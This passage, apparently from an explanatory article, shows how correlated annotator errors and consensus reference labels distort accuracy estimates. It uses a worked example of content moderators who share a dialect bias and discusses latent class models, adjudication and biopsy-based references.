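If A and B made independent mistakes, they would sometimes disagree. They never do, so the method can fit their answers only by estimating that neither ever makes a mistake. It then counts every disagreement as an error by C.

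Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in medical data models, which overestimate the accuracy of observers who share errors and underestimate the accuracy of independent observers in the same group. Torrance‐Rynard's *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* reports that the bias is relatively small in many situations but can be more serious when a disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms, as in population screening. The moderators' situation is similar, because few posts are offensive and A and B flag many harmless ones.

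Checking how well the model fits the answers may not reveal shared errors. Three experts and two classes produce eight possible combinations of answers, whose frequencies contain seven independent numbers. The model also has seven adjustable numbers, one for the class shares and six for the error rates, and it fits the moderators' answers perfectly. Larger panels produce more independent frequencies than the model has adjustable numbers, so its fit can be tested, but van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues show in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that these tests can still miss shared errors.

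Newer methods try to estimate the dependence between annotators. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of annotators to measure how strongly the two tend to vote together. Their method outperformed voting and Dawid-Skene in three tests with AI models as the annotators. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) presents a method meant to make a group of annotators with correlated errors count as roughly one vote.

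Giving A and B one vote between them would stop them from outvoting C, but the vote would then be tied on the 336 posts where C disagrees with them. The team can't tell from the moderators' answers that C is right on 288 of these.

### When the consensus is the reference label

If a team uses its experts' majority vote as the reference label, the majority is right 100% of the time by definition. No other team can beat it, because every departure from the majority counts as an error. The moderators' results would look like this:

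| | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 68% |
| A or B | 100% | 68% |
| C | 66.4% | 92% |
| A model that copies A | 100% | 68% |
| A perfect model | 68% | 100% |

For the same reason, when a system is built to predict a panel's consensus, as the one by Kelly and colleagues was, scoring it against that consensus cannot show that it has better judgement than the panel.

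Consensus labels also favour the people who voted. Suppose three experts and a model are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no cases, and all their errors are independent. Each expert matches the majority of the three on 84% of cases, because the expert's own vote helped to decide it. The model matches it on only 74%. The experts would therefore seem ten points more accurate than the model, although all four are equally accurate. Leaving an expert's own vote out of the reference label removes this advantage.

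Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that imperfect human labels can sometimes support a weaker claim, that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. Two annotators with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ agree whenever both are right, which happens in at least pᵢpⱼ of cases if one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. The annotators' average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's 100% agreement with themselves. If average agreement is 64%, average accuracy is at most 80%.

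A model that matches the consensus on 85% of cases would then beat the average annotator, as long as its true accuracy is at least 85%. Its accuracy will be at least that high if, where the consensus is wrong, the model is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. A shared bias violates that assumption. The moderators' average agreement is 85.1%, so their average accuracy can be at most 92.2%. A model that copies A matches the consensus on every post, so it would pass the test for beating the average moderator, but it is right only 68% of the time, compared with 76% for the average moderator.

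An imperfect reference label can also make a team member look less accurate than it is. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* points out that shared errors increase a test's agreement with its reference but don't necessarily make the test look too accurate. For example, if a test and its reference are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, they agree on only 82%, which is the test's measured accuracy. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every case. The measured accuracy matches the true 90% when the error correlation is 0.44.

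### Is there one right answer?

Dumitrache and colleagues treat disagreement as information about the case and keep every answer instead of forcing a consensus. They score each answer by dividing its number of votes by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts for all the answers. For the sound that ten people described, "animal" scores 0.79 and "dog barking" 0.47. They also judge the case, the annotators and the answer categories together, because an unclear sentence can make careful people look unreliable.

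Disagreement can also contain information about the annotators. Readers from different communities may reasonably differ about whether a joke is insulting, and a single "offensive" label doesn't show whose reaction it represents. Even a method designed to keep disagreement can lose minority views. Dumitrache and colleagues remove likely spammers partly by looking for people who consistently disagree with others. They check samples by hand, but a careful annotator like C could still look suspicious.

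The opposing view is that many tasks have a correct answer and that some experts get it wrong. A patient either has cancer or doesn't, however the experts vote. On this view, preserving a wrong diagnosis as a perspective could harm the patient. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, hold that researchers should estimate a test's accuracy against a gold standard, but acknowledge that an error-free one is often unavailable.

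The two views conflict less once a team asks whether any later observation could show that someone was wrong. If a biopsy could, the team can treat the doctors' disagreement as a probability and test it. Among lesions that seven of ten doctors call malignant, for instance, biopsies might show that 70% are, or only 40%. If no observation could settle the question, as with whether some jokes are offensive, the team can try to predict how different groups of readers will respond. Its predictions can be accurate, but a claim to judge offensiveness better than all of those readers would have no clear meaning.

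### Which reference labels support a claim of higher accuracy?

| Reference label | What a team can show with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | That it beats the experts, even where they were unanimous | Treatment may change the outcome, or nobody may record it |
| Biopsy or another stronger test | The same, within the limits of the test | Doctors may test only the patients whom someone flagged |
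| Separate experts with more time or evidence | That it beats the original experts and their vote, but not the separate experts | The separate experts may share the original experts' bias |
| Vote of the same experts | That it matches their consensus more often than a single expert does | The consensus always scores 100% |
| The team's own answers | Nothing about accuracy | The team marks its own work |

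Biopsies are much stronger evidence than a vote, but they can also miss errors that experts share. If doctors take biopsies only from patients whom at least one reader flagged, a cancer that every reader missed looks like a correct negative. Following all the patients for several years finds many of these cancers. A pathologist also has to interpret the biopsy, and pathologists often disagree about early melanomas.

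Adjudication, in which separate experts settle the reference label, works best when the adjudicators don't know what the original experts or the model answered. They also need something the original experts lacked, such as more time, further tests or knowledge of a dialect. Three more moderators with the same background as A and B would probably make the same mistakes.

A team can often detect a serious shared bias with little work by checking a random sample of the cases on which its experts agree. A and B both flag the same 520 posts, of which 320 are harmless, so a random sample of 20 would contain about 12 harmless posts. Someone who knows the dialect could check all 20 in a few minutes. A and B never disagree, so the team would miss the bias if it checked only disagreements.
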